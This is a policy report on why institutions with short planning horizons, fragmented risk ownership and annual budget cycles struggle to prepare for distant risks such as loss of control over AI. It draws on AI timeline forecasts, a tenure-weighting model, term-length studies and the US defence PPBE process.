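# Institutional planning horizons and responsibility for long-term AI risk

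## Planning horizons, risk owners and how distant AI risk is

Governments and companies decide which risks to deal with over fixed periods, such as a budget year, a posting, a term of office or a product plan. A harm expected after that period tends to get little money or attention, even when everyone involved agrees that it is serious. This matters to researchers who study AI risk because some of the worst harms they foresee have usually seemed well beyond any budget or posting. The main one is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. As of late 2026, people disagree about whether such harms are still that far off.

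### Horizon, lead time and owner

A block of flats has a roof that will fail in about ten years. Its managing agent works on a one-year contract and sets the service charge a year at a time. A planning horizon is how far ahead an institution or official looks when weighing costs, benefits and risks, and the agent's is one year. Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it in place. For the roof it is perhaps eighteen months, which covers a survey, quotes, a residents' vote and a summer of scaffolding. A risk owner is the named person or body that must manage a risk and answers for it if it is neglected. The roof may well not have one, because the agent will have moved on by the time it fails, the residents' committee changes every spring, and the landlord assumes that the agent is dealing with it.

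The agent starts planning for the roof twelve months before it fails, but work had to start eighteen months before, so even a perfectly diligent agent starts six months late. In general, an institution with planning horizon H and lead time L has H − L in which to argue, find the money and decide. When L is larger than H, that margin is negative and even a competent institution starts too late. It can fix this by looking further ahead or acting faster.

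The periods that shape planning horizons in practice are short.

| Period | Length in years |
|---|---|
| Gap between a leading AI company's model releases | often under 0.5 |
| Company quarter | 0.25 |
| Annual appropriation (a legislature's permission to spend money for a stated purpose within a stated time) | 1 |
| Tour of duty (the fixed period a military officer spends in one post) | often 2 to 4 |
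| Electoral term | 2 for the US House, 4 for the US president, up to 5 for the UK House of Commons, 6 for the US Senate |
| Future Years Defense Program (the US defence department's spending plan) | 5 |

For most of these periods, the time remaining also shrinks as the period passes. The defence department rolls its five-year plan forward annually, but an officer or programme manager halfway through a three-year tour has eighteen months left. Over a fixed term, the average time remaining is half the nominal length.

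Many documents look further ahead than this. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey that asked more than 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. But a minister can read such a report and still set a one-year budget without considering it. A ten-year outlook becomes someone's planning horizon only when that person weighs present costs against it.

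### Many hands, and six tests of ownership

A longer planning horizon would not get a long-term risk dealt with if dealing with it were nobody's job. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that so many officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected both common solutions. Hierarchical responsibility puts all the blame on the person at the top, who may have inherited the decision or never heard of it. Collective responsibility spreads the blame over the whole organisation, which gives no one in particular a reason to behave differently. He preferred personal responsibility, based on causal and volitional criteria. Roughly, people answer for an outcome if something they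 did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance.

The problem extends well beyond ministries. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) treated it as a feature of complex organisations generally. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are such organisations.

Some philosophers think the difficulty is overstated. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argued that theorists are too quick to declare a gap "in principle" and that these conclusions come more from their method than from the cases. A responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, differs from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. For example, the agent didn't report the damp, the committee didn't ask, the landlord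 didn't set money aside, and nobody is responsible for the roof as a whole. Fragmentation is probably the more common problem with long-term risks. It is also easier to treat, since an institution can name one owner for the whole risk in advance.

Naming alone achieves little. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, a risk owner needs both accountability for a risk and the authority to manage it. Authority without a budget is hollow, so money has to come with it. Thompson's condition about ignorance adds information: officials who never hear of a danger cannot fairly answer for it. Accountability has to mean that something happens to the owner personally, or it slides back into the collective kind. Those four conditions would do for a harm due next month. A later harm needs two more, because the owner may leave before the protective measure is ready, and the next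 person in the post may not know that the duty exists. The result is six tests of ownership:

1. Authority: can the owner order the protective measure, or stop the activity that creates the risk?
2. Money: does the owner control funds for it, or have a dependable claim on them?
3. Information: does the owner learn of the danger in time, including from people who would rather keep quiet?
4. Time in post: does the owner stay at least as long as the lead time?
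5. Personal consequences: does neglect cost the owner a job, pay, reputation or legal standing?
6. Handover: does a successor take on the duty explicitly, with the money and the information attached?

Few real owners would pass all six, but outside arrangements can make up for some failures. An independent watchdog is a body outside the executive's direct control that reports publicly on whether duties are being met. It can create consequences that a superior would prefer to waive. A commitment device is a rule, law or fund that makes it harder for later decision-makers to abandon a plan. It can keep a duty in place when personnel change. Neither arrangement helps much if the owner has no authority to begin with.

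### What "distant" can mean

People call a risk distant for different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Some harms are late, with a known but far-off date, such as a power station that will need dismantling in 2060. Others are uncertain in date. The next pandemic could begin in thirty years or next week, so each successive official can bet that it won't happen during their time in office, and most of them are right. Still others are slow to build up, like a rise in sea level, so no single year looks like the year to act. Climate change is both late and slow, which is what Mark Carney meant when, as governor of the Bank of England, he spoke of a "tragedy of the horizon".

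Extending the planning horizon helps fairly directly with harms expected far in the future. It helps much less with a harm whose date nobody knows, for which the institution needs to stay ready and be able to act quickly. For a slow harm, it needs a threshold agreed in advance, so that someone has to act when a measurement crosses it. Until recently, most people would have said that catastrophic risk from AI was distant in all three ways.

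### How late is it now?

The case for treating AI risk as distant has weakened. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather do research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

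Their biggest single piece of evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model.

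They then made projections with several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing what to try next, gave July or September 2027. The estimate was late 2027 using Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research work AI now does, and mid-2028 using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on measurements from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, though it thought them very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

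Others moved in the same direction. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the news site Defense One, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were overreacting.

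More people expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the arrival of a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

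That survey predates the METR estimate, and its near-term forecasts already looked too slow before it closed. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the 2050 figure slightly earlier, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because underestimating progress on benchmarks does not show how long it will take to fully automate research.

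The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He holds that AI will behave like a normal technology unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Commenting on Anthropic's automation figures, he pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and still need their engineers. He expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify, and so to remain the bottleneck. METR's estimate counts against part of this, because it is evidence that overall progress at one company has sped up, not just that AI writes more of the code. It does not settle whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

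### The date is still uncertain

Forecasts that change this much are themselves a problem for planners. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. His median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 between mid-2024 and April 2025. His estimate for artificial general intelligence was the end of 2029 by August 2025, and "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" by November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving his median for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed, but the November 2026 jump followed within three months. The milestones differ, so the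 figures do not form a single series, but they changed too often for an annual budget process to keep up.

Mowshowitz sensibly concludes from this that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies entirely on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer. He also expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so part of the harm could still build up slowly even if the technology arrives quickly.

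Risk owners have to be ready for AI risk to fall either within their institutions' planning horizons or beyond them. If the AI Futures Project is right, the risk already falls within nearly every horizon longer than about a year, and the limiting factor is lead time. An officer who began a three-year tour this autumn, for example, will still be in post at the end of 2027. If the median expert is right, the risk falls beyond all of these horizons.

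### Does attention to later harm let people off for present harm?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting them dominate. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people makes any present injury seem negligible, although the 1% is only somebody's opinion. They also argue that a company takes no commercial risk when it warns publicly about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if the AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can look responsible and avoid answering for discrimination, manipulation or environmental damage today.

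The argument from future generations is now somewhat less relevant. If the danger could arrive in 2027 or 2028, it threatens people alive today, which is enough to justify preparing for it. The probabilities are still matters of judgment, as Loi and colleagues say, but METR's estimate can inform that judgment. The point about incentives still applies. It is easy to promise to manage a future catastrophe if you face no consequences, and that is a failure of ownership whenever the harm might occur.

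Companies routinely manage near-term and long-term risks together. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also ask whether its carbon-heavy business can survive the next thirty years, and neither concern discredits the other. Different executives raise them, and the firm matches its effort to the size of each risk and checks that the two responses are compatible. After looking at all the risks, it may decide to tolerate one, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. On this view, a regulator can address bias in public services and prepare for loss of control over AI at the same time, and some measures, such as audits of algorithms, might serve both purposes.

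The strength of the reply depends on whether attention and money are scarce. Loi and colleagues think they are, and that long-term work already takes too much of both; they cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But inside a ministry or a company, short-term work may well crowd out long-term work. The chemical company copes because separate people hold the two jobs. If one executive with two years left in post holds both, they will usually put the spill first.

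## Why people in short posts give less weight to later harm

An executive with two years left in post can put this year's spill ahead of a thirty-year risk without being lazy or short-sighted. They will answer for the spill, and somebody else will probably answer for the later harm, if anyone does. A simple formula, made up for this report and not fitted to data, illustrates how strong this effect can be and which parts of it an institution could change.

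### A simple weighting model

Let w(T) be the weight that an official gives to a harm T years away, where 1 means that it counts as much as the same harm today:

w(T) = d^T × [s(T) + (1 − s(T)) × k]

Here d is the ordinary yearly discount factor, which reflects most people's mild preference for sooner over later. s(T) is the chance that the official is still in the post after T years, and k is the share of the official's concern that remains after leaving, whether through conscience, reputation or legal exposure. If k is 0, the official gives no weight to anything that happens after leaving, while if k is 1, leaving doesn't reduce the official's concern and the length of the posting makes no difference.

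Suppose the harm is ten years away, d is 0.97, and people are equally likely to leave at any time, so that s(T) = exp(−T/mean tenure). With a mean tenure of 33 months, a figure from US weapons programmes, the chance of still being in post after ten years is exp(−10/2.75), or about 0.026. Discounting multiplies that by 0.74, so with k at 0 the weight is about 0.02. A mean tenure of eight years, the length of one unusually long naval post, raises the weight to 0.21. If mean tenure stays at 33 months but k rises to 0.3, the weight is 0.23.

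| Mean tenure and k | Harm in 1 year | Harm in 5 years | Harm in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months, k = 0 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 8 years, k = 0 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 33 months, k = 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 8 years, k = 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million now and prevents £10 million of damage in ten years. The official in the first row values that benefit at about £0.2 million and rejects the safeguard. The officials in the next two rows value it at more than £2 million and pay for it. Discounting for ordinary impatience alone would leave the benefit worth £7.4 million. Most of the loss comes from the likelihood of leaving, which works like an extra discount rate. In the 33-month post with k at 0, each additional year of delay reduces the weight given to a harm by about a third.

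Consequences that people still face after leaving a job can therefore matter as much as a longer term. For the ten-year harm, a k of about 0.27 raises the weight as much as nearly tripling the mean tenure. Raising k makes even more difference, relative to longer tenure, for later harms. At twenty years, the weight is 0.04 for the eight-year post with k at 0 and 0.16 for the 33-month post with k at 0.3. Even the official in the first row gives a harm one year away two-thirds of full weight, so a short posting would be a poor excuse for ignoring AI risk if the 2027 forecasts are right.

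The assumption about departures favours the long post because it allows some people to stay well beyond the eight-year average. If everybody left after exactly eight years, nobody would still be there in year ten and the 0.21 would drop to zero. The value of k is a guess, and it probably shrinks over time as legal time limits expire and people forget who decided what. Among the tests of ownership, s(T) represents time in post, and k covers personal consequences and conscience. The formula leaves out authority and money, so an official could give a harm full weight and still be unable to do anything about it.

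### Promises, successors and debt

Policymakers who care fully about the future can still make poor long-term policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that knows the effects of its actions and has a fixed objective that everyone accepts. They showed that if it always picks the best policy for the current situation, it can end up with a worse result than if it had committed to a rule in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

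"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are there, the government will find it sensible to protect them. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

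The algebra is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be people's choices in two periods, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S social welfare. People's first choice depends on the policies they expect, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and their second depends on the policies and on what they did before, so x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ sets

∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

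A government that could commit itself in advance would include another term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁]

People's expectations about later policy affect what they do earlier. By the second period the houses have already been built, so the government ignores this effect.

Kydland and Prescott wrote that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the whole future into account. This problem is therefore different from short tenure, and neither a longer term nor a higher k would solve it, because even a ruler for life would build the levees. A commitment device would help, in this case a law against building on the plain.

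Turnover causes a further problem when the next person in the post wants different things. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (1990) modelled two parties that alternate in power and disagree about how to spend public money. A government that expects to lose has a reason to borrow, because it can spend the money on its own priorities and leave most of the repayment to its rival. In their model, a government borrows more when the parties disagree more and when it is less likely to stay in office.

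Governments in Alesina and Tabellini's model may actively prefer to leave less behind, which the simple formula misses because it assumes only that officials care less about harm after they depart. A minister might believe in a preparedness fund and still decline to build one up, expecting the next minister to spend it on something else. Handover rules can therefore do more than preserve records, because a minister has more reason to save money if the successor has to keep it for its original purpose.

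### Careers and reputations

Reputation is one of the main things that could keep k above zero. The usual starting point is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which circulated in 1982 and appeared in a journal in 1999. Future employers cannot observe a manager's ability directly, so they infer it from results. Managers know this, so they work hard to look able even without a bonus. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least, and weakens as the manager's track record grows.

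These career concerns encourage people to produce results while others are still judging them. A programme manager who keeps this year's budget under control can show it at the next interview, but one who prevents an accident in year twelve has nothing to show. If the accident does happen, an employer would have to trace it back through several managers to find out who skimped. Career concerns therefore have little effect on k unless somebody records who decided what and later checks the record against events.

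Wanting to look competent can also push officials towards bad decisions. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also wants to look competent. The regulated company knows its own costs, and it threatens to publicise any decision that is mistakenly tough while keeping quiet about those that are mistakenly generous. Able regulators can tolerate this threat, but less able ones are generous too often because generous mistakes stay hidden.

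Leaver tested the idea on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, a commission ought to review its prices, but a review can start a dispute. When operating costs were near the bottom of their range, a six-year term for commissioners was associated with a chance of review about 12 percentage points higher than a five-year term, with no difference when costs were near the top. An extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The study was not an experiment, so the results depend on how well its statistical controls work.

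For long-term risk, it matters which decisions bring consequences for an official, as well as how large those consequences are. If an official suffers for halting a project that turns out to have been safe, but never for approving a dangerous one, more exposure to consequences will make them more reluctant to halt anything.

### Lotteries for term length

Comparing countries with long terms of office to countries with short ones proves little, because they differ in so many other ways. A few legislatures have unintentionally avoided this problem by drawing lots to decide which members would serve shorter terms. They did this after an election for every seat at once, so that later elections could be staggered.

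*Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) uses two lotteries that set legislators' term lengths in Argentina. The country returned to democracy in December 1983 with 254 new members of the lower house. Officials split them into two groups balanced by party and province, and on 20 January 1984 they drew lots to decide which group would serve four years and which two. In 2001 the Senate used a lottery to assign terms of two, four or six years. The study compares how hard members worked during the first two years, when everyone was still serving.

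Argentine legislators with longer terms worked harder. J-PAL's summary *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports that they scored higher on a combined index of effort, by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. In the lower house, committee attendance was 50.8% for two-year members and 6.3 percentage points higher for four-year members. Floor attendance was 79.8% for two-year members and only 2.5 points higher for four-year members.

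Dal Bó and Rossi favour an "investment payback logic" to explain why members with longer terms worked more. Work on a bill or a committee brings benefits over several years, and someone with a longer term is more likely to be there to receive them. The evidence doesn't support the explanation that members with short terms were out campaigning. The gap in the lower house did not widen in the second year, when the two-year members faced re-election, and senators with six-year terms outworked those with four-year terms when neither group had a campaign to run. Members in competitive seats responded more to term length than those in safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway, which is roughly what s(T) would predict.

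In an earlier draft, *Term Length and Political Performance*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2008) gave two theoretical reasons to expect less effort from members with longer terms. A member with four years can put off effort until the election is closer, and can spread the same amount of work over more time. They suggested that learning on the job outweighed both effects. They also checked the weeks before the draw and found no difference between the two groups. Still, a single ball settled every term in the lower house, so the comparison is between two groups rather than 254 separately randomised people.

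The American evidence is patchier. *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2016) studies the state senates of Arkansas, Texas and Illinois. All seats there come up for election after redistricting, and a lottery then gives some senators two-year terms and others four-year terms. In Texas, two-year senators abstained on 4.5% of votes in the 1993 and 1995 sessions, compared with 2.4% for four-year senators. In 2003 the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%. The 1993 draw took place almost three months into the session, and the groups did not differ significantly before it. In Arkansas, two-year senators introduced an average of 20.6 bills, compared with 30.7 for four-year senators.

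In Illinois, term length had no detectable effect on how often senators abstained or how many bills they introduced. Titiunik speculates that senators in a full-time legislature with more staff can campaign and legislate at once. Shorter terms did not bring senators' voting closer to the politics of their districts in any of the three states, though defenders of short terms would have hoped for this. The chambers have only 31 to 59 members, so the tests could easily miss modest effects. She also warns that lengthening everyone's term might change how legislators deal with one another, which a comparison between colleagues cannot reveal.

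These studies are good evidence about effort but much weaker evidence about foresight, because a senator can attend every vote and introduce thirty bills that only concern the next year. They also compare terms of two, four and six years, which are all short compared with a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### From effort to foresight

In *Fiscal Policy and Politicians’ Term Length*, Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025) compared 21 US states that extended governors' terms from two years to four between 1937 and 2008 with states that had not yet done so or never did. Longer terms reduced state spending, which averaged 7.4% of state income, by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Day-to-day spending fell significantly but capital spending did not, which they interpret as a shift towards far-sighted investment.

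Their own figures make that reading doubtful. Capital spending also fell, by an estimated 0.1 points from a base of 1.6%, while day-to-day spending fell by 0.3 points from a base of 5.7%. These are proportional falls of roughly 6% and 5%. The rounding is coarse and the capital estimate is imprecise, but nothing here suggests that governors with longer terms built more for the future, and they may just have run smaller budgets.

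In the same study, the share of elected governors with a college degree rose by about 17 percentage points after the change, and the share with experience in state administration rose by about 19. Longer posts may attract different people as well as change how the same people behave, and neither the weighting formula nor a lottery held after an election can capture an effect on who seeks the post.

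Some governments do accept costs now for benefits decades away, even with elections every few years. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared how Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States set up and later reformed their public pensions. Canada's 1997 reform, for example, raised contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003 to build up a fund before the baby-boom generation retired. Workers and employers felt the cost at once, while most of the benefit would come well after the next election.

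Jacobs argues that such investments need three conditions together. Politicians must feel reasonably safe from losing office over the short-term sacrifice. They must believe that the sacrifice will bring later benefits. And they need institutions that let them impose it even when organised groups would rather shift it to someone else. A long formal term can help with the first condition, but so can a safe seat or an agreement between parties not to exploit the issue. This fits the weaker response of safe-seat legislators in Argentina.

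The second condition doesn't depend on how long officials stay in their posts, and it looks like the hardest one to meet for AI. Pension planners could count the people who would retire in 2030, but ministers deciding whether to prepare for loss of control of AI have forecasts that differ by decades and much less agreement about which preparations would work.

### The case against long terms

Short terms exist for good reasons. Ten of the thirteen original US states elected their governors every year, and defenders of short terms argued that they stopped incumbents from building political machines to keep themselves in power. Dal Bó and Rossi note that in the classic economic models, by Robert Barro and John Ferejohn, more frequent elections leave politicians with less discretion and make them work harder for voters. Frequent elections also let voters remove a bad choice sooner. The framers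 of the US constitution saw these benefits, though they also worried that officials on very short terms would avoid necessary but unpopular policies.

Long tenure can also bring officials too close to the people they deal with. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci compared Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. They also used the introduction of a two-term limit, which gave sitting mayors one potential extra term. More time in office led to fewer firms bidding, public works costing more, and the same local firms tending to win again. Their preferred explanation is that mayors and favoured bidders gradually come to collude.

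Leaver's results point the other way. Commissioners with longer terms held more price reviews when costs fell, whereas they should have held fewer if longer terms made it easier for electricity companies to capture their regulators. The two findings are compatible because the officials' powers and terms differ. Mayors hand out contracts, and the Italian study measures time accumulated through re-election, while the commissioners had a guaranteed term and mostly decided whether to confront a company. A long guaranteed term therefore looks safer for an official who inspects or sets limits than for one who also hands out money, though a difference between five and six years is weak evidence about a term of fifteen.

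Long appointments can weaken democratic control because they protect officials from political pressure, some of which is legitimate. Dal Bó and Rossi cite work on central banks by Christopher Waller and Carl Walsh, who showed that long appointments shield monetary policy from political swings but also stop it from adjusting when the public's preferences change. An official's knowledge can also go out of date. Someone who took charge of AI risk in late 2025 on a ten-year term would have seen some prominent forecasts shorten sharply within the first year. A power to dismiss officials who don't keep up would reduce this problem, but it would also shorten the tenure they could count on.

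## How budget cycles decide which risks get money

An official who cares about a future harm and will be in post long enough to deal with it still needs money. Most governments grant money one year at a time, at the end of a process that began long before. The US defence department's process is a useful example because the department publishes a lot about it and its designers intended it for planning several years ahead.

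### From guidance to spending

Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defence, set up the Pentagon's budgeting system in 1961 to tie spending to strategy. Its four phases are now planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the department expects to spend the money.

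In planning, officials turn national strategy into a list of priorities, the Defense Planning Guidance. In programming, each armed service works out what it would buy and whom it would employ over five years, and a central office of analysts reviews the proposals. In budgeting, the comptroller takes the first of those years, checks the prices and asks whether the services could spend the money in time. The president then sends the request to Congress, which has to pass an appropriation before the money can be spent in the last phase, execution.

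| Phase | Who leads | Main document | Dates for fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Under secretary for policy | Defense Planning Guidance | Due February 2027 |
| Programming | Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | Program Objective Memorandum (each service's five-year proposal) | Services submit in summer 2027 |
| Budgeting | Comptroller | Budget Estimate Submission, then the president's budget | White House budget office in December 2027, Congress in February 2028 |
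| Execution | Comptroller and the services | Spending and performance reviews | From 1 October 2028 |

In practice, the phases overlap. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024), from a two-year inquiry that Congress ordered, notes that the services spend at least a year on their proposals, so they start before the guidance meant to direct them comes out. Programming also overruns, often leaving two to four weeks for budgeting instead of the ideal six to eight.

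The five-year figures go into the Future Years Defense Program, which covers the year of the request and at least the next four, so the fiscal 2029 edition will run to September 2033. The commission credited the process with counteracting short-term thinking, and five years is long by the standards of public budgeting. But the later years are only a forecast, and an item in year five is easy to promise because the department can push it back in next year's plan. Major weapons now take around twelve years to deliver, so the programme doesn't cover even the department's main business from start to finish.

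### What a distant risk needs to get through

A measure against a long-term risk needs a sponsor, a budget line and a result that somebody can measure.

Whitley, Bexfield and colleagues (2023), in *Support for the Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform Commission*, asked current and former officials what happens when a programme manager wants money for a new technology. If the manager offers to cut something else in the same programme, superiors treat the change as little more than a technical correction. Otherwise they get suspicious, because the manager seems to rank the new item below everything in their own programme but above what is in everyone else's. Yet offering a cut is also risky, because a superior may accept it and give the money to another project. Someone worried about a harm in 2040 has to win this argument against colleagues who need money next year,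 and then defend the result in every later budget cycle.

The department arranges its budget request by service and type of spending, such as aircraft procurement for the Air Force, so a danger that cuts across the services has no obvious place in it. This is why Whitley and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how to fund AI. Some wanted a central account that could pay for advances as they came along. Others wanted the money inside each weapons programme, because they thought a central account would cut technologists off from the people who use the technology. For a safeguard against a shared risk, the central account looks better, because a programme manager who is short of money has little reason to protect spending that mostly benefits other programmes.

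Measurement is probably the hardest of the three. In spring 2020 the department's analysts modelled a COVID outbreak in basic training and forecast thousands of cases, with some deaths. Two real outbreaks at training sites had already stopped at around forty known cases, with no deaths. According to Whitley and colleagues, senior leaders had no confidence in the model, and training continued after a short pause. The leaders were right on that occasion. But a sponsor who wants to prepare for something that has never happened, such as loss of control of an AI system, has mostly models to offer, and would do better to ask for something countable along the way, such as the number of systems inspected or the time it takes to shut one down in a drill.

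### A need identified in January 2027

Suppose an official realises in January 2027 that the department needs a new protective measure. The department is four months into spending its fiscal 2027 money, and its fiscal 2028 request is due at Congress within weeks. The first budget the measure can join in the ordinary way is the one for fiscal 2029, because the services are still preparing their proposals for 2029 to 2033. If the measure has a sponsor and a matching cut, it can enter a service's proposal by the summer, pass the reviews and reach Congress in February 2028. Funding, and therefore work on the measure, can start on 1 October 2028 at the earliest, about 21 months after the official recognised the need.

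These dates are from Whitley and colleagues' worked example for January 2025, moved forward by two years. The reform commission heard that an issue often takes two years, and sometimes four or more, to get through every phase, including contracting, which suggests that the dates are too early. The wait can also be longer for a need identified later in the year. One identified in August 2027, after the services have submitted their proposals, would normally wait for fiscal 2030, which begins 26 months later.

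If the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is right, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive while the measure is still under review. If the median expert's date of 2050 is right, the harm lies some 17 years after the five-year programme ends, and nobody in the process has to quantify it. A single budget cycle suits risks roughly two to six years away, but it can be too slow to deal with nearer ones and too short to cover more distant ones.

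Defenders of the process reply that the department has faster ways to change its funding, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. It can amend a request after sending it, or "reprogram" money, which means moving funds that Congress has already granted from one purpose to another. Small transfers need no permission, but larger ones need the agreement of the congressional defence committees and can take many months. Whitley and colleagues counted $8–10 billion a year in large transfers between 2015 and 2022, and about $2 billion a year in small ones. According to the Department of Defense's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025), the department asked to start 61 new programmes this way between fiscal 2020 and 2023, and all four committees approved 43 of them in full. Congress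 can also pass emergency funding, as it has for epidemics.

The budget process can move quickly for a danger that everyone recognises. Officials told the Commission on PPBE Reform that late changes go through when senior leaders consider them important enough and all parties agree on what to change. AI risk is still too disputed to meet that condition.

### Stopgaps and expiring money

Congress often fails to pass a full budget before the fiscal year starts. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds funding at the previous year's level and generally forbids the Defense Department to start anything new. Congress did not pass the full budget for fiscal 2022 until March 2022, almost halfway through that fiscal year. In March 2025, when the department again had no full budget, a military official told Robertson and Albon that the result would be "kind of a disaster"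 (*Uncertainty is the only constant in the Pentagon's budget outlook*, 2025).

Stopgaps are particularly bad for measures against new risks. An established programme can continue at last year's level, but a measure against a newly recognised danger is almost by definition a new start, which stopgaps generally don't fund. If Congress were as late with fiscal 2029 as it was with fiscal 2022, the measure from January 2027 would wait about 26 months instead of 21.

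When money arrives late, the department also has less time to spend it. Its operating funds, which pay for things like training and maintenance, last one year, and officials lose whatever they have not committed by 30 September. Money for research and weapons lasts longer, but it now has an expiry date, which it did not in the 1950s and 1960s.

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied the effect of such deadlines on 14.6 million federal purchases made between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies made 8.7% of their purchases by value in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The rush was greatest for building repairs, furniture and office equipment, and IT.

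To see whether the late purchases were worse, the economists used official ratings of 686 large IT projects costing $130 billion in total. The American Economic Association's summary of the published results, *Use it or lose it* (2017), reports that projects from the last week of the year had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower quality score. About 26% of them received one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 3% of projects from the rest of the year.

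The model behind the study explains why sensible officials end up doing this. An agency has a budget B and spends x₁ in the first half of the year and x₂ in the second. The value of the spending in each half is α × v(x), where α varies with events and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In the first half the agency knows α₁ but not α₂, so it maximises

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B

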